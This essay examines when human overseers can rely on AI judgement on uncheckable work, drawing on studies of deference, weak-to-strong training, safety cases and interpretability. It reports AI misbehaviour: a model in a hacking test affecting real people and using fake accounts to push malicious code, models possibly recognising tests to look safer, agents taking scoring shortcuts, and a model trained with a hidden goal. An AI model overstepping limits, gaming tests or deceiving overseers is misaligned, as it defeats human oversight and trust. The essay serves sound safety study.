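Suppose an AI system reports that its successor is safe to release. The overseer has split the report into parts and asked AI critics to look for flaws in it, but still cannot tell whether it is right. The remaining option is to check the system that wrote the report by looking at its training, its test record and whether other systems agree with it, much as a layperson might check an engineer's degree, past bridges and colleagues' opinions. The table compares AI systems with bridge engineers on the features that make it safe to rely on an engineer.

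| Feature of bridge engineering | How far AI work has it |
|---|---|
| The work resembles earlier work with known results | Often for routine tasks, but much less for research that nobody can check |
| Outsiders can see and count failures | Yes in tests with known answers, but an error in a safety report may stay hidden |
| There is a margin for error | Yes if an AI's bridge design must still meet the design code, but a verdict of "safe" has no margin |
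| Competent people check the work independently | Only if the checkers do not share the system's mistakes |
| Somebody watches the result and can stop it | Developers can monitor a system and shut it down, but they may not follow what it is doing |
| The people responsible lose something if they are careless | The developer may, but the system has no licence or savings to lose |
| Investigators find the cause of failures | Potentially better than for engineers, because they can rerun the same system |

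### Many tests, but shared mistakes

An engineer may design a few dozen bridges in a career, but a developer can test an AI system on 30,000 design problems with known answers. If the system solves them all, the 3/*n* rule puts its error rate on similar problems below one in 10,000. Testers can also repeat a problem with one detail changed, because a fresh copy of the system, unlike a person, won't remember the first version. If the system's verdict on a bridge changes with the name of the firm that designed it, testers can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether the bridge is safe.

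AI systems are easy to copy, but using more copies to check for a flaw may not make it more likely to be found. If ten engineers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 10 billion. But if an AI system misses the flaw because of something in its training, ten copies will probably all miss it.

Consulting AI systems from different companies is a weaker way to catch mistakes than one might hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

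Developers also replace their systems much faster than engineers retire. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. Less than three months later, METR (2026) published another for Mythos 5.1. The second assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

An AI's past record is weaker evidence of its accuracy after an update, even if the new version is probably just as good. Suppose the old version was wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. You are 90 per cent sure that the new one is equally accurate, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the update raised the error rate to 5 per cent. You should then expect an error rate of about 0.6 per cent, six times the old one, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the update. People can easily reduce this doubt when they can check the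 answers. If the new version gets 100 fresh questions right, the chance that its error rate is 5 per cent falls below one in 1,000, but nobody can run that test on questions without known answers.

### When the system recognises a test

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's normal safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

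Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training could explain it, or the newer models could have realised they were being tested. If a model had 43 clean runs, an overseer could use the 3/*n* rule to estimate that it misbehaves in fewer than 7 per cent of such runs. But that estimate would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use if it had recognised the runs as tests.

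More tests do not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system would misbehave in real use, including a 5 per cent chance that it would also recognise every test and behave well in it. A long series of clean tests rules out only the other 5 per cent, in which the system would misbehave in the tests too. The chance of misbehaviour in real use then falls from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent (5 divided by 95), and passing more tests does not lower it further.

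Human experts also take more care when somebody is watching. But an engineer usually cannot choose to be competent only during inspections, and the finished bridge has to carry traffic whether or not anyone watched the work.

### Replacing and weighing, applied to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks what people should do with the output of an AI system that they rightly regard as more reliable than themselves. He prefers a weighing view to a replacement view, which he calls AI preemptionism.

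The case for replacement is the track-record argument again, and it looks stronger for AI. A diagnostic system does not get tired, has no career to protect and may be more accurate than any doctor. But Lange thinks that the usual objections to replacement get stronger too:

- Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know, and so discard evidence that it never had.
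- A system may also choose what its users read, which makes it harder for them to discover that it is wrong. Lange thinks that AI systems give fewer warning signs than people do, such as hesitation.
- A doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any reasons that she understands.

The point about warning signs fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubt and contradict itself. The worry about discarded evidence is more serious, because a patient can see that a doctor has not opened their file but may have no idea what an AI system took into account.

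Lange's own rule is that users should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four cases:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

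He gives three further arguments for this approach. It keeps human experts in practice, because they have to watch for these cases. It justifies human control on grounds of accuracy, not only morality or politics. It also explains why distrust of an AI system can be reasonable, since deference is not warranted until the system has been shown to be reliable.

Lange presents his rule as a weighing view, but in practice it is close to the limited replacement view that Constantin and Grundmann defend, which makes similar exceptions. If a user finds that none of the four cases applies, they defer without further weighing.

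His first condition matters most for overseers. If nobody can check a kind of work, nobody can directly validate a system on it, so under this condition overseers should not defer to the system unless its success on other work is good evidence about this work. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. He thinks the closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical trials and let doctors question odd results.

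### When people overrule AI

Keeping people involved can make decisions worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, while adding AI raised it when the people were better.

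A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in the same year shows how large the loss can be. They gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 for those without, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, though the confidence interval ran from 2 points to 30. The doctors who had GPT-4 would probably have scored higher if they had let it answer.

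Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found a reason for such losses when they studied radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated their own reading as independent of the AI's, although both came largely from the same image. This is the double counting that defenders of replacement warn about. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a person or the AI rather than both.

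But people also follow AI systems when they should not. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
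| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These studies are good evidence that an untrained habit of second-guessing is a poor safeguard. They support replacing the person with the AI where researchers have already shown that the AI is more accurate, as they can with X-rays and written cases, but not for work with no known answers. Vaccaro's results suggest that human involvement helps or hurts depending on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, and for such work the overseer does not know which is better.

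### What makes people defer

People often decide whether to rely on AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if they have also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

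In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The study used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

Many chatbots now show users a series of reasoning steps. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this makes a chatbot look like a thinker that knows more than its user. They cite studies in which the written steps did not match how a model had reached its answer, and another in which a supposed explanation with random content increased trust. They do not claim to have shown that displayed reasoning increases deference, and their argument still needs to be tested directly in an experiment.

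They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models to justify their answers to users. This goes too far for overseers, who can use written reasoning to find mistakes. But an overseer should not become more confident just because the reasoning reads well, since developers train models to write well.

### Reliance and trust

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. We rely on both doctors and cars, but a patient can feel betrayed by a careless doctor, while it makes no sense to feel betrayed by a car that won't start. Some philosophers therefore think that nobody can really trust an AI system, and that talk of trusting one lets its developers avoid responsibility for what it does.

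Even reliance alone is hard to justify. One approach is transparency, which means finding out how the system produces its outputs. A common method is to use a second program to explain the first. But the second program may also be wrong or biased, and a third program used to explain the second could have the same faults. Knowing how a system works also may not show that its outputs are right. Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95 per cent accuracy. Someone could list every facial feature it used and still have no reason to think that those features reveal who is a criminal.

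The other approach, computational reliabilism, accepts that nobody can follow the system's workings and looks for outside signs that its method usually gives good results. There are three kinds:

- technical quality, including good data and proper testing
- a sound basis in established science
- scrutiny of the outputs by other scientists

During the Covid-19 pandemic, an AI system identified baricitinib as a possible treatment. Other researchers warned that it could increase infections in some patients, and the team behind the system became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The criticism made the final recommendation more credible than the system's original output.

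Deferring to an AI because of how it was trained and tested is much closer to how drivers come to rely on bridges, but it has two weaknesses. A system that is usually right can still make a rare mistake that kills someone. And when people have only a few signs of reliability, they give them too much weight, which Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few". An overseer who knows only a system's benchmark scores risks relying on them too much.

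People value an honest expert partly because that expert takes the same care when nobody can check, so goodwill matters even to an overseer who just wants the right answer. An overseer of an AI system likewise needs to know whether it works as well on questions where no one could detect a bad answer. The overseer can investigate this without deciding whether machines have motives.

### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

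Researchers cannot measure accuracy on questions to which nobody knows the answers. They can, however, pretend not to know some answers, train a system without them and then look. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves:

1. They trained a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, on questions with correct answers.
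2. The weak model answered new questions, making many mistakes.
3. They trained a much stronger model, GPT-4, on the weak model's answers.
4. They compared it with a GPT-4 trained on the correct answers.

They measured the share of the gap between the weak model and the best possible result that the strong model recovered:

*share recovered = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) / (strong model taught correctly − weak model)*

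If a weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, a strong model trained on correct answers 90 per cent, and a strong model trained on the weak model's answers 84 per cent, the last model recovers 24 of the 30 percentage points between the other two, a share of 80 per cent. It would recover none of that gap if it copied all the weak model's mistakes.

On language tasks, the best method recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap, probably because GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge and the weak model's answers were good enough to show it which task to do. But plain training on the weak model's answers recovered only about 10 per cent in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This is worrying because that task is the closest to teaching a system what people want.

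The best method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when the weak model disagreed. An overseer who used this method would be training a system to overrule the overseer's own judgements. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could see that GPT-4 was usually right to overrule the weak model. An overseer who could not check the system's work would have no such answers to compare it with.

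Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. GPT-4 may find a small model's mistakes harder to imitate than human mistakes, which are common in its training data. That data also included many correct human discussions of similar tasks, but there may be no such text about work beyond human ability.

Later experiments had mixed results. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained only on easy questions often did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. This is encouraging because people can check the answers to easy questions. That year, Wenkai Yang and colleagues gave strong models conflicting aims, such as being helpful and being harmless. Some behaved well in areas the weak teacher understood but badly in areas it did not, and this became more common as the gap in ability between teacher and model grew.

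In April 2026, Anthropic reported on a team of Claude agents that looked for better weak-to-strong methods. Human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97 per cent. Their best method recovered 94 per cent on mathematics but only 47 per cent on coding, and it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it in training a full-sized model. Some of the agents also found shortcuts, such as running code to get the right answers without using the weak teacher. Anthropic noticed the shortcuts because the task had a score and known answers.

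These experiments show that a strong system can sometimes do much better than its teacher, but not that it will do so on a particular uncheckable task. As with hurricane forecasts, the most useful evidence would be how quickly performance falls as the teacher gets weaker or the questions get harder. Even that would justify extrapolating only slightly beyond the measured range.

### Greenblatt's conditions for handing over safety work

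*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, considers the most extreme form of deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks that deferring in a hurry would be extremely dangerous and that gaining more time would be much better. But if developers have no more time, he thinks it could be their best remaining option.

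His conditions are demanding:

- The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate.
- They must let people modify them or shut them down through an official process, and must not try to seize power.
- They must really try to do good work on vague, difficult questions where nobody can check the result.
- Their judgement must be about as good as that of the best human safety researchers, including in fields that give little or no feedback.
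- All this must hold when thousands of copies work for months, doing what would take people decades.

The systems do not have to be perfect at first. Greenblatt hopes that if they are good enough, they will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and that those successors will do the same. He is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it is to achieve. The systems could also get worse over time, as with Tom's advisers, if one with slightly poor judgement chose a successor that shared its faults.

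He recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They would also work so fast that there would be little need for more capable systems, and they could decide later whether building those was safe.

He suggests several ways to test whether a system is ready. As in Carlsmith's proposal, developers could see whether it rediscovers results kept out of its training data, or compare its work with good unpublished research. They could see whether it cheats on tasks designed to make cheating an easy way to get a high score. They could also give it trial projects. If people plan to defer for five months and the system works 50 times as fast as a person, a one-month trial would cover about four years of human work. But people might need years to check the result.

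Greenblatt acknowledges that these tests depend on large assumptions. They assume that the system is not faking good behaviour, that it does not act differently because it notices the test, and that nobody has tampered with its training data or can later take control of it with malicious inputs. He leaves it to other research to show that these three assumptions hold. The tests also assume that ordinary changes in the system's work over time will not be enough to make them badly misleading.

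This makes his tests much more useful for finding out whether a system is competent than whether it is honest. An overseer would like to know both, but the tests assume honesty, which matters more. Even with these assumptions, he does not expect behavioural tests to give high assurance.

### What outside evaluators have found

Deference has been part of the formal discussion of AI safety for some time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

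| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as reliable as human decision-makers judge it safe |

They expected developers to move down this list as AI systems became more capable. Developers need to make an argument from trustworthiness before an argument from deference, because the advisers have to give their best judgement consistently.

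Current practice is still near the top of the list. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that conflict with what people intend. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. An overseer would want this evidence about a source, but the four parts are not fully independent. If models had learned to recognise tests, the earlier models' good record and the current models' good results would both be weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that behaviour changes suddenly as models grow.

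In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Clymer's terms, they accepted an argument from inability but were not convinced by the one from trustworthiness.

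This is a good reason not to panic about those models, but it does little to justify deferring to them, since a system's inability to do much harm does not show that people can rely on its judgement. The argument also gets weaker as the models become more capable. METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks, although other evidence suggested that the model could not yet fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk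 Report* (2026).

The reviewers also had less independence than a good bridge inspector. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Better access would help, but evaluators would still lack a reliable way to measure the risk, whereas a bridge inspector knows what a dangerous crack looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

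### Looking inside the system

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Their work could give overseers evidence they can never have about a human expert, whose thoughts they cannot inspect. It could also help with models that recognise when they are being tested. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's work on one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its original results had therefore made it look somewhat better than it was.

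Such evidence is becoming more important because models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the model's words could miss any reasoning the model doesn't write out.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. That has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on research that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, and its researchers use interpretability to investigate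 why a model misbehaved. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

If a monitor finds a plan to deceive, the overseer has a strong reason to stop and investigate. As with an AI critic, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that there is nothing to find. Durán and Pozzi's worry about using one program to explain another also applies here, but researchers can partly address it by planting a secret in an AI and checking whether the tools reveal it.

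In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence that access to a model and its training can reveal things that conversation does not. But the study tested only one model with one hidden goal, and the teams knew there was something to find.
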